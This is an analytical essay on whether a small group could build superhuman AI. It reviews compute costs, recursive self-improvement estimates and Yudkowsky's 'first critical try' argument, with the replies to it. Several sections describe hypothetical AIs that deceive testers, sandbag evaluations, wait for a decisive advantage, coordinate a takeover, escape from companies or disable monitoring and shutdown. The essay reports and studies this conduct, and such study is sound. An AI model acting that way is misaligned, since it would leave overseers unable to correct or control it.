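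The weakest part of Christiano's argument is its assumption that a slightly worse version is worth having. Language models fit this assumption, since people found uses for models far weaker than today's. A brain-like learner might not, since Byrnes expects it to seem useless until it is nearly finished. But Christiano would be wrong here only if the method looked bad to specialists as well as to buyers, and specialists can compare how quickly two small systems learn even when neither is useful.

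### Why research needs large computers

Even a group with the right idea has to run experiments to test it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, while 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Estimates are similar for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an openly documented family of models.

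That ratio would not by itself rule out a small group. If the final run uses 10^24 FLOP, the estimate for thirty years of a human brain, and is a tenth of the total, the project needs 10^25 FLOP. That is ten months on a thousand rented H100s instead of one month, at a cost of about $14 million. The greater difficulty is that many experiments may have to be large. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one, and some changes help only big models, so a group that can afford only small runs will discard some good ideas.

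Economists usually assume that better methods and more computing simply multiply. If *C* is ability, *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute, then

*C* = *A* × *T*.

But measurements by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggest that past improvements have helped large runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also consider an extreme case:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*.

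The expression min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of *A* and *T*. A better method raises ability while *A* is below *T*. Once *A* reaches *T*, there isn't enough computing to use further improvements, and ability stays at *T*² until someone adds chips.

Suppose a small group has 10 units of training compute and a large project has 1,000. The units are arbitrary, and only the comparison matters:

| Quality of method (*A*) | Small group, simple model | Large project, simple model | Small group, limiting model | Large project, limiting model |
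|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 5,000 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose the large project is stuck with a method of quality 5, which gives it an ability of 5,000. In the simple model, the small group overtakes it by finding a method of quality above 500. In the limiting model, the small group's ability never exceeds 100, whatever it discovers. To overtake the large project, it would need about 71 units of compute, seven times what it has. If the small group finds a method of quality 1,000 and the method leaks, the large project, with a hundred times the hardware, ends up with ten thousand times the small group's ability.

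The real relationship is probably somewhere between the two models. Cunningham and colleagues caution that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they worked at companies that kept buying more chips. If computing were scarce, researchers would have little reason to look for such methods and no way to confirm that they worked. People or AI systems limited to a fixed amount of computing might instead find methods that make ever better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this tendency of inventors to look where the rewards are directed technical change.

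The small-group claim could still be right. The brain is the result of a search under tight limits on energy and size, and it learns well within them. The record of the past decade is good evidence about what big companies find when they look for ways to use big computers, but much weaker evidence about what a determined search for methods that run on small computers would find, because nobody has spent comparable sums on one.

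### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Recursive self-improvement is another way a small group might get around its shortage of chips. Whether it would work depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

Cunningham and colleagues express AI's ability to speed up its own progress as the product of three quantities: how much algorithmic progress a given increase in research effort produces, how much research effort rises when models improve, and how much models improve when algorithms do. The product has much the same role as *k* in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile. If it is above 1, AI can speed up its own progress without extra people or chips, but if it is below 1, progress slows unless people keep adding resources.

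They take the return on research to be about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on research were both roughly tripling each year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and estimate that the last quantity is about 6.5. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires

1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1, or *x* > 0.15.

For gains to sustain themselves, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive, over a period in which its models gained 16 points. That is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The product is then about 0.56, so an initial gain would grow to a little over twice its size and then stop growing.

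The estimate is rough and may have errors in both directions. The authors think the engineers very likely overstated their gains, which would mean the loop is weaker than estimated. But the authors also think the loop is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. An average over the past two years could miss a recent change of that size.

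In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) draws on the same model but is more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which would put the product at 0.1 to 0.2. Naam argues that real research is harder for AI than benchmarks suggest, that ideas become harder to find as a field advances, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing down. As of September 2026, he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. But he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that the data are poor, so a few months of new data could overturn his estimate.

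An experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, comes closer to a small group's situation. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors were still making gains, at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% increase in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a group with little hardware can't yet achieve a breakthrough by leaving agents to work on the problem.

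Large companies also benefit from a feedback loop in which a better model brings in more revenue or investment, which they use to buy more chips and train a still better model. This loop can continue even if the purely algorithmic one fades. A group that keeps its discovery secret can't grow this way, because selling the discovery would reveal it.

All these estimates concern language models and today's ways of improving them. They are strong evidence against a hobbyist's modest language model improving itself into something superhuman. They are much weaker evidence against Byrnes's scenario, which relies on a different method and doesn't require an AI to improve itself.

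### How much better than a brain

A large enough improvement in efficiency would make every argument about chips irrelevant. Jacob Cannell, who has worked on neuroscience, deep learning and graphics programming, argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that such an improvement is unlikely because evolution has already come close to the maximum efficiency that physics allows.

Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Cannell assumes that the brain performs about 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or 10^-13 joules (roughly 600,000 electronvolts) per operation. A millionfold improvement would leave about one electronvolt per operation. Cannell says that is too little for reliable conventional computing, which erases information as it goes and needs a minimum amount of energy to do so. Computers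 that never erase information could in theory use less than that minimum, but he expects them to be very large, highly sensitive to errors or dependent on exotic materials.

He also doubts that much better software remains to be found. Animals have had neural networks for half a billion years, and evolution reached similar designs in several separate lineages. AI researchers arrived at neural networks too. He compares this with video games, where programmers quickly learned to use nearly all of each new machine's capacity. Even the most skilled programmer couldn't make a modern game run on a 1970s Atari.

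Cannell argues that AlphaZero, the game-playing program that Byrnes uses as a model of sudden progress, gained its ability through more experience rather than more efficient learning. It trained on 5,000 of Google's AI chips and played far more games of Go than any person could in a lifetime. Go is also so simple to simulate that a small, fast network can master it, and most of a human brain's capacity is wasted on the game.

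The physical part of this argument is much stronger against systems vastly more efficient than a brain than against one that only matches it. A brain running on ten watts for thirty years uses about 2,600 kilowatt-hours, which costs a few hundred dollars at ordinary electricity prices. If brains are near the limit of efficiency, the minimum energy needed is very low by the AI industry's standards. Cannell himself estimates that training a human-level system would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. A well-funded small group could manage the lower figure.

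A group that reached human level with little compute would find it harder to go further. Cannell assumes that each new level of ability requires another training run, perhaps ten times as large as the last. On a thousand H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes a month, the next takes ten months, and the one after that takes eight years. A large project could do all three in weeks. Unless the system found much better software along the way, the group would soon need other people's computers.

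Shortly after GPT-4 came out, Cannell estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips and that only about 10% would be available to rent at any time. He concluded that an AI couldn't suddenly rent or steal enough to become thousands of times larger. This is less reassuring now because the industry has grown, and Anthropic's site in Indiana alone has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. But Cannell adds that new hardware also strengthens everyone else, so each year in which no system races ahead leaves the next one with more capable people and machines to overcome.

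### A world that already has strong AI

Together, these arguments suggest that large laboratories will reach very capable AI first, even if a cheaper method exists. The small group's system would then appear in a very different world from the one Yudkowsky imagined in 2008. Banks, governments and cloud companies would be using their own strong models to look for flaws in their software and watch for intruders. Investigators would use similar models to trace suspicious chip purchases. The new system might be far cleverer than any person and still be outmatched, because its main opponents would be other AI systems.

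The defenders' AI systems would also outnumber the small group's. Even by Byrnes's estimate, eight H100s could run only about 30 brain-like minds at human speed. A single large data centre could run far more defensive systems than that, even if each needed much more computing power. The defenders would also have a head start, and could study the new method once they learned of it.

This assumes that the strong AI already in the world is on people's side. Yudkowsky told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that no single AI system will race ahead of the others than that AI systems as a group won't race ahead of humanity. They might agree to cut slow and defenceless humans out of the economy. Hanson replied that AI systems would rely on property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating people would put those institutions at risk. If Yudkowsky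 is right, the large projects may have settled humanity's fate before the small group succeeds, which would make the small-group claim less important.

Byrnes replies that even in a world full of language models, a new system with a large enough jump in ability would find plenty of unclaimed resources to seize, because earlier systems can take only the opportunities within their reach. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky used the term "resource overhang" for something similar, a store of inaccessible resources that becomes available to whoever first finds a way to reach it.

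A newcomer that gets far more useful work out of each chip can outbid the current users. Defenders will have repaired the security flaws their own models can find, but a much stronger system may find others. It could also find scientific discoveries and profitable businesses that weaker models missed.

This reply depends on how far the newcomer is ahead of the best existing AI, since its lead over people no longer decides the outcome. Every improvement in ordinary models leaves fewer resources unclaimed. A system that would have overwhelmed the world of 2020 might have only a modest advantage after ten more years of progress in language models. The reply is strongest if Byrnes is also right that those models will stall well short of superhuman ability.

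The outcome also depends on how quickly the newcomer can gather the resources it finds. In 2008 Yudkowsky said that his case would still hold if the system took two years to gain great power. Hanson pointed out that if others noticed the system after one year, they would have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years may be difficult but is "hardly unheard-of". Secrecy would be harder if the system were outbidding other customers for hundreds of thousands of chips during that time.

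## The case that the first serious mistake would be final, and the replies

If people destroyed a dangerous system in time, as Hanson expected, they could build the next one more carefully. Yudkowsky thinks that with superhuman AI, the most important mistake will leave nobody able to learn from it.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky set out the argument in June 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, using the simple methods it described. His example comes from neural networks. In the field's first decades, most networks passed their signals through an S-shaped function that works badly when there are many layers. A simpler function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone, works much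 better. Researchers took decades to find and adopt it, and they had that much time because a network that worked badly did no harm.

He expects people to face superhuman AI without the textbook and without decades of harmless failures. His argument has four premises:

1. People can safely test a method of alignment only on systems too weak to kill everyone if the method fails.
2. At some point the method will have to work on a system that is strong enough to do so.
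3. That system and its circumstances will differ greatly from anything people have tested.
4. If the method fails then, nobody will be able to try again.

If all four are true, a method has to work the first time it really matters, and Yudkowsky thinks no method people are on track to develop will.

Yudkowsky still doubted in 2022 that people could hold AI back for long. He guessed that two years after the leading project became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do so too. A careful project that builds only weak, safe systems doesn't solve this, since a careless one can build a strong system later. Solving the problem by a deadline would be very hard by historical standards even with unlimited safe retries, he wrote, and so would solving it in a single try with unlimited time. He thinks people face both a deadline and a single try.

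Much of the 2022 list is about how conditions change as a system becomes more powerful. A weak system whose aims differ from its makers' has a good reason to behave well, because they would catch it and retrain it if it didn't. A strong system may be able to win a conflict with them. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) points out that lending someone ten dollars can't show whether to trust them with a billion. The borrower could repay the ten dollars and steal the billion without having changed as a person.

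He also argued in 2022 that tests on weak systems would miss many problems. One problem is that a system may behave well to fool its testers. If this deception appears about as early as the typical problem, around half of the other problems will appear only after it, when the testers can no longer trust what they see. And if ability rises suddenly, several safeguards may fail at once.

### Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

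NASA launched Viking 1 towards Mars in August 1975. Its designers had foreseen that it might need fixing after launch, when no engineer could touch it, so they built the lander to accept new software by radio. It worked on the surface for six years, until its battery began to wear out. The existing program ran the battery for a fixed time after each charge. On 11 November 1982, engineers sent an update that would instead keep the battery above a minimum voltage.

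The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. With the antenna pointing the wrong way, the lander could no longer receive commands, so the engineers couldn't send a correction. They tried to work out where the antenna was pointing but never regained contact.

Yudkowsky takes this to show that a channel for remote repairs doesn't make a distant machine any less distant, just as wings don't make an aeroplane weightless. If an error damages the channel, the distance is as much of an obstacle as it was at launch. In AI, the equivalents of this channel are monitoring, retraining and the ability to switch a system off. People can recover from many mistakes while these work, but a mistake that disables them is much more dangerous, and a capable system could have reasons to disable them.

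Yudkowsky uses Mars Observer to show the limits of testing. NASA launched this $813 million probe in September 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later. *Mishaps in Space*, a Space.com article about a book on spacecraft failures, dates the loss to three days before the probe was due at Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked, fuel and oxidiser vapour collected in the pipes over eleven months of weightlessness, and the mixture exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics almost perfectly and had experience with earlier probes, but no test on Earth could reproduce those eleven months. Yudkowsky accepts that the mission would have failed much sooner without this knowledge and that it came close to working, but he concludes that "humanity had not learned enough".

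Yudkowsky's example of a failure that leaves no second chance is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began building in 1929. The forts had underground railways and air conditioning, and would have easily held in the First World War. The planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to take at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through it, which would give France time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through quickly and France fell. France had many chances to win battles but only one to win the war, and Yudkowsky says that people may likewise survive thousands of small errors with AI and still have only one chance to get the whole project right.

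These cases show that careful people can fail at such projects, but not how often they do. Yudkowsky chose three failures, and one of them, Viking 1, landed safely on Mars at the first American attempt before it failed. People also landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after practising each part of the mission in conditions similar enough to teach them what they needed. Yudkowsky would answer that rocket engineers understand their machines far better than AI researchers understand theirs. That is a good reason for pessimism, but it is a different reason from having only one try.

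Experience can also mislead. *A brief history of space missions lost to human errors* describes the loss of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight in 1996. A sideways velocity exceeded 32,767, the largest number the computer could store in the format it used. The engineers had left this value out of the software's protection against such errors because they believed it could never cause trouble, which was true of the previous model, Ariane 4. The case supports Yudkowsky's point that a method can work well until conditions change. But the engineers corrected the software, and Ariane 5 flew for another 27 years.

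Space engineers have generally improved. In the book *Mishaps in Space*, David Harland and Ralph Lorenz take the view that failures are becoming rarer and less serious. A former aerospace engineer who commented on Yudkowsky's essay gives figures for cubesats, very small satellites that often use standard parts. Until about 2009, roughly half of them never made contact or went silent within days of launch. The failure rate later fell to around 20%, but the commenter thinks this was mostly because builders had more tries, since companies launched many copies of the same design and universities bought parts that had already flown.

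Other readers objected that the Maginot Line had worked as intended. They said French planners built it to push a German attack north into Belgium, where the main French army would meet it, and France fell because that army lost. Yudkowsky replied that French war games had revealed the danger in the Ardennes and that commanders had dismissed it. The essay also mentions Chernobyl in passing, and another reader similarly said that at least two people had calculated how the reactor could explode under the conditions in which it later did, but that officials thought the remedy was too expensive.

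If these accounts are right, people in both cases had useful knowledge before the disaster and didn't act on it, so more testing would not have helped them much. France also regained its independence four years later, because other countries were still fighting Germany. If AI defeated humanity as a whole, nobody would be left to help.

### When a try becomes critical

In 2024, Joseph Carlsmith analysed critical tries in terms of decisive strategic advantage. Until AI systems have such an advantage, people are safe because the systems couldn't overpower them even if they tried. After that, people's safety depends on the systems not trying.

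The argument shows only that a mistake would be final if it led an AI with a decisive advantage to use that advantage. It doesn't show that the *first* serious mistake would be final, because earlier mistakes can be very serious and still teach people something.

Carlsmith also points out that a critical try need not be dangerous, because a failure can be impossible to recover from and still be very unlikely. Anyone who drinks from a bottle of water is betting their life that it isn't poisoned, and couldn't learn from being wrong, but the bet is very safe. People might even succeed on a critical try without knowing how, if ordinary training happens not to produce systems that plot against them. Relying on that without good evidence would still be reckless.

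He distinguishes four kinds of advantage:

| Kind of advantage | What it means | Can people avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from any other | Yes, if the rest of the world stays strong enough to resist every single system. Carlsmith thinks this should be a goal |
| Coordination | A set of AIs could take over by working together, and they are able to do so | This is harder. People would have to rely less on AIs to guard against other AIs, or prevent them from coordinating |
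| Short-term correlation | If a set of AIs each seized power within a short period, humans would end up with almost none, even if the AIs never coordinated | This is harder still, because cutting the AIs off from each other isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same thing could happen through separate seizures of power over a long period | This is easier than over a short period, because people have more time to notice and reverse each seizure |

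Carlsmith counts copies of a model as one AI if they share an origin and work towards the same result. A company that runs a million copies of one model may therefore be running a single powerful AI, even if it has given the copies separate tasks.

Protecting people from one AI can make a group of AIs more dangerous. If only a superhuman defender can stop a superhuman hacker, people will need many such defenders, and the defenders may be able to take over if they join the hacker. Carlsmith thinks people will probably end up in this position if AI development continues without limits. People could also defend themselves with AI tools that don't pursue goals of their own, software whose properties humans can verify, and technologies that favour defence over attack. Blocking private communication between AIs might help while they are only slightly superhuman, but he expects it to be difficult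 once they are far more capable.

The AI defenders that would help contain a small group's accident therefore also make it more likely that AIs could take over together. Yudkowsky compares using AIs to guard each other with hoping that different poisons will neutralise one another. He says that everyone dies if this plan fails, so it too has to work on the first try.

AIs that never communicate could still act at about the same time. Suppose one escapes from a company in one country and another escapes elsewhere. People may have dealt with the first before the second escapes if the two are six months apart, but they may lose control of both if the gap is only days. A war or natural disaster could give many systems an opportunity at once. The first visible rebellion might do the same, by keeping the defenders busy or by leading other AIs to conclude that they should join before it is too late.

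### Learning something and learning enough

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He agrees that AI systems might disempower humanity permanently in an abrupt coup, and that alignment has to be right on the first critical try. But he says Yudkowsky often moves from this to the different claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano thinks they can learn a great deal. They already have small models of alignment failures to study, and goals to work towards in understanding what happens inside AI systems.

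He also disputes the size of the change in conditions. Developers keep training their systems as ability rises, so they don't have to rely on a weak system's good behaviour surviving a leap to superhuman ability. Each method has to work only on a system somewhat more capable than the last.

Christiano replies that researchers can study in advance how a system might deceive its testers and so hide other problems. He argues that if they fail to solve deception, people die whatever the other problems are, and if they solve it, they can see the other problems and work on those next. He concludes that overall success isn't much less likely just because deception hides other problems. That is right if people have time to deal with the problems one after another. But if AI ability jumps and several problems appear together, as Yudkowsky expects, researchers may solve deception too late to help with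 the rest.

Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, had privately written a similar list of disagreements. He thought the phrase "first critical try" downplayed what people can learn from non-critical tries. He added that systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers chances to catch them and improve their own methods.

Yudkowsky answers that people can learn a lot and still not learn enough. One of his defenders in the discussion under the 2026 essay compares this to a painter asking whether this month's sales will cover the rent. Saying that the painter is ignoring how sales bring in money doesn't answer the question, because the painter is asking how much they will bring in.

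The same point can be made against Yudkowsky, who needs a reason to think the lessons will fall short. Several people in the discussion said that the essay doesn't provide one, and that the real disagreement is about how much carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones. Marks restated his view that there is some chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe at each level of ability, and that work with weaker AIs can reduce it substantially. Researchers can test methods on these systems, and use them for alignment work and to strengthen the world's defences. How much this helps depends on how long people have, how well they use the time, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones.

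Christiano expects AI to be especially helpful with research. By the time it can double the pace of AI research, he thinks it will also be able to speed up alignment research greatly, partly because checking a good idea is usually much easier than having one. Yudkowsky is more doubtful. He thinks a data centre full of genius-level AIs might still be unable to align the next generation, but he would count it as a victory if they could keep the world stable and were clever enough to notice when they couldn't align the next system. The first AIs with a decisive advantage would then not have to be vastly superhuman, which would give people a much easier goal.

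### How new, and how many tries

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, tried to reconcile the two sides in the same discussion. He thinks "first" is a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit was very unlike anything before it, while a space capsule identical to ten successful ones except for its crew is hardly a first try.

He expects superhuman AI to be much closer to the new rocket, for three reasons. Developers usually combine many changes in each new model. The model may also detect when it is being tested, unlike a car in a crash test. And thousands of copies working together for months will come across ideas and arguments that no test contained, and may change their goals.

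Kokotajlo also expects more than one critical try, because each generation of AI will help build the next and any generation might turn out to be misaligned. If each try has a probability *p* of failing and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

He thinks people would have about a two-thirds chance of passing a single critical try if the only other difficulty were their usual optimism about their own projects. With two such tries, the chance of failing at least one is 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or 56%. With five, it is 87%. But if each try had only a 1% chance of failing, five tries would carry a total risk of about 5%. The argument therefore depends heavily on the risk of each try, which the lack of a second chance doesn't determine. Kokotajlo himself estimates an 80% or 90% chance of failure if companies race ahead with their present plans,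 largely because of secrecy, competition and poor understanding of AI.

The tries probably wouldn't be independent, because people and well-behaved AIs would learn from each success. Another commenter observed that learning has to be fast if the tries never end. Suppose the risk is 1/2 on the first try, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. The chance of surviving *n* tries is then 1/(*n* + 1), which keeps falling towards zero even though each try is safer than the one before. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving never falls below one half. Kokotajlo and Marks both expect the tries to end, however, once AIs can handle the problem for all later generations.

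Kokotajlo suggests two ways to make a critical try less dangerous. People can make it less of a first try by running very realistic tests that the AI doesn't recognise as tests. They can also make it less critical by using several layers of monitoring and protection to stop one failure from becoming a catastrophe.

### Whether an AI gets only one try too

A reader of *Irretrievability* asked whether an AI that wanted to take over would have the same problem. It couldn't rehearse a real takeover either, and people who caught it would probably change how they trained and guarded its successors.

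The possibility of early, failed takeover attempts is a serious difficulty for Yudkowsky's argument, especially if AI gains its advantage by degrees. Carlsmith notes that an AI's chance of taking over would rise gradually, perhaps from 1% one year to 20% the next. If some systems try while their chances are still low, most will fail, and people will have very useful evidence of the danger. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds only if misaligned systems wait until they are likely to win, or if people miss the warnings or fail to act on them.

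Christiano doubts that AI systems could wait without revealing their abilities, because developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, and this training works against any system that holds back. But this is better evidence that people will know an AI's abilities than that they will know its goals. A system could do excellent work every day while waiting for a chance to pursue different goals.

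Readers raised other reasons not to rely on early failures. An AI whose failed attempt goes unnoticed can try again another way. Companies may treat the first clumsy attempts as ordinary security problems, fix the particular weakness each time, and become overconfident. Records of the failures might also teach later AIs what to avoid. Whether early attempts help people more than they help AI depends on who notices them and how they respond.

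### Deadlines and tries

A sceptic in the discussion asked whether any extinction risk is *not* one-shot in Yudkowsky's sense. An asteroid, extreme global warming or a generation of brilliant but psychopathic engineered humans could also destroy humanity irreversibly. If "one-shot" means only that extinction is permanent, the term adds nothing.

Yudkowsky mostly accepted the comparison. He agreed that the asteroid was one-shot and that engineered humans could be, although he thought they would be a much easier problem than AI. In his view, even global warming is a problem that people have to live through without being able to go back. In this broad sense, the sceptic is right that every extinction risk is one-shot. The term then describes the severity of a failure but not its likelihood.

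Another commenter proposed a more useful definition: a try is critical if making it is likely to prevent any further tries. An asteroid usually sets a deadline rather than making the first try critical. If it is ten years away and the first deflection mission fails, people can learn why and send another. If their only plan is a shield close to the Earth, they won't know whether it works until the asteroid hits it, when it will be too late to build a better one. Superhuman AI resembles the shield because a misaligned system with a decisive advantage could prevent people from building a better system.

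People could also practise on harmless asteroids, which obey the same laws of motion as dangerous ones. They can practise on weaker AI systems too, but nobody knows how closely those resemble the dangerous kind.

A further comment compares this with the fear that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful as the one you are worried about, then one a fifth as powerful, and so on, doesn't help unless you know how the danger depends on the size. Small explosions can provide measurements for a good theory of that relationship, but without the theory they show only that small explosions are safe. Christiano's gradual training likewise gives people many intermediate results, but somebody still has to explain why those results predict the next one.

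### Correction against drift

One commenter suggested dropping the argument about the number of tries and borrowing from control theory, the study of how to keep machines and processes on course. On this view, a system drifts away from what people want while people correct it, and disaster follows if the drift is faster than the correction for too long.

This describes all three of Yudkowsky's cases. On Viking 1, the rate of correction fell to zero when the engineers lost the use of the antenna. On Mars Observer, vapour built up undetected for eleven months, so nobody knew there was anything to correct. France misjudged both rates, expecting the Germans to advance more slowly than they did and its own troops to move into place faster.

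Whether people can undo a mistake depends most on how fast the misaligned system gains power. Suppose its power doubles at regular intervals, and people can no longer stop it once it is about 1,000 times as powerful as when it first went wrong. They then have about ten doublings (2^10 is 1,024) in which to notice the problem, agree on what to do and do it. That is ten months if power doubles every month, but only ten days if it doubles every day.

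If better defences let people stop a system a million times as powerful as it was at the start, they gain only ten more doublings. That is ten extra months if power doubles monthly, but only ten days if it doubles daily. Slowing growth so that each doubling takes three times as long gives people three times as long to respond. Each day sooner that they notice the problem also gives them one more day to fix it.

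The calculation also shows why gradual improvement in AI isn't enough. Yudkowsky points out that German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France couldn't rebuild its defences between the first battalion and the second. A reader replied that AI might develop slowly enough for something like a worldwide ban on training frontier models to take effect partway through. Both can be right, because gradual change helps only if people can respond quickly enough to keep up with it.

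Fixed rates of drift and correction don't account for a capable AI that could conceal its drift by doing badly in tests on purpose, and could interfere with the people and tools meant to correct it. This could make AI worse than Yudkowsky's examples, because Mars Observer's engineers faced no deliberate concealment and the German army had no control over French mobilisation plans. The commenter who proposed this approach accepts that ordinary control theory doesn't cover an opponent with its own strategy. If an AI can reduce the rate of correction to zero, as the software update did on Viking 1, even very slow drift will eventually be fatal.

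### Which premises need evidence

The premise that people can safely test only weak systems is almost true by definition. A strong system with no way to act on the world might be an exception. Yudkowsky rejected this in 2022 because people would still have to read the system's output, and he thinks that alone would let something much cleverer than they are manipulate them. His argument is plausible for a vastly superhuman system but less convincing for one slightly better than the best people, which is probably the kind people would test first.

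The premise that someone will have to rely on a dangerous system is a forecast, and people's choices could change it. No single AI has to become stronger than everyone else combined. Stopping AIs from gaining a collective advantage will be harder if companies, armies and governments keep handing them work. Despite his disagreements with Yudkowsky, Christiano also expects AI to become wildly superhuman eventually, and thinks getting everyone to refrain from building it would be a difficult policy problem.

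The premise that nobody could try again is sound if a system with a decisive advantage tries to take over. But alignment can fail in other ways. A commenter pointed out that a system might cheat at its tasks or misunderstand them without wanting power, and people could survive that and correct it. Some of the damage might still be permanent, but people would be there to learn from it. The chance of a final failure at a critical try is therefore roughly

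P(alignment fails) × P(the AI seeks power, if alignment fails) × P(it succeeds, if it seeks power).

Chances of 50%, 20% and 80%, for example, multiply to 8%. Raising the middle figure to 95% gives 38%. Yudkowsky would put the middle figure high, because power helps with almost any goal and a system can't achieve its goal if people switch it off. Others think a badly trained model is more likely to be confused or dishonest in small ways than to have a long-term plan. The definition of a decisive advantage determines only the last of the three figures.

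The remaining premise is that conditions will change too much for tested methods to keep working. The historical cases show that even a modest change can defeat good engineers, but they don't show how much conditions will change in AI. Experiments on whether alignment training carries over to new situations can give some evidence, though failures will be more informative than successes. There is little reason to trust a method with a strong system if it already fails when moved from one weak system to another. Success across a long series of increasingly capable systems would be a real reason for hope, but none of those systems will have been in a position to win against humans.

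## How fast the cost of training falls, and for whom

A small group without a great insight could wait for training to need less compute. Researchers keep finding better methods and data, so the compute needed to reach a given ability falls each year. Training GPT-6 Astra on eight H100s would take nearly 10,000 years with present methods, but training an equally capable model on them might take far less time with future methods. How much less depends on how quickly the required compute falls, and published estimates range from a factor of about 1.5 to a factor of 60 a year.

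How much cheaper training helps a group also depends on what the group wants to do. It could run a strong model that someone else has trained, copy an ability by training its own model to a level others have already reached, or be the first to reach a new level. Cheaper training helps far more with copying than with being first, which is what the small-group claim requires.

### Three times a year, or six

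The best-known estimate is that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), for which Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI collected results from hundreds of language models built between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a formula for how well a model predicts text, given its size, amount of training data and date, and attributed to better methods the improvement that size and data couldn't explain. By that measure, the compute needed halved about every eight months, and methods became about 22,000 times as efficient in all.

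Ho has since become more doubtful about such figures. His review of the evidence, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a range of 1.5 to 64 times a year for the 2024 estimate. The formula also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could make the growth up to nine times slower.

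Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method and got about six times a year:

1. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability, on which GPT-4 has 1.60 points and GPT-5 has 2.65.
2. They looked at families of models that share methods and data but differ in training compute. Within a family, ability rose by about 0.168 points whenever compute grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7).
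3. They compared the best models of successive years and found that ability had risen by 0.297 points a year more than extra compute could explain.
4. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The figure of 0.168 is the weak point. Only three model families had enough published data, all of them Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The estimate is 5× a year for Llama, 4× for Llama 2 and 20× for Llama 3.1, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1× to 50×. The method also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. Ho's own best guess, meant to allow for the later stages of training, is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

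### Catching up with a model that exists

A small group that copies others' work needs less compute the later it starts. This fall in compute is called catch-up progress, and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute measured it directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), using models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores on the index, he fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and nearly 60-fold a year in an average weighted by how much he trusted each line. His overall estimate for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

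Alibaba trained one of its Qwen models with roughly a tenth of the compute it had used for another released about seven and a half months earlier, and the newer model did better on most tests.

But each of Scher's lines is based on at most eight models, and one line falls 30,000-fold a year. In Ho's even stranger example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Extending that over twelve months would imply that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, each year.

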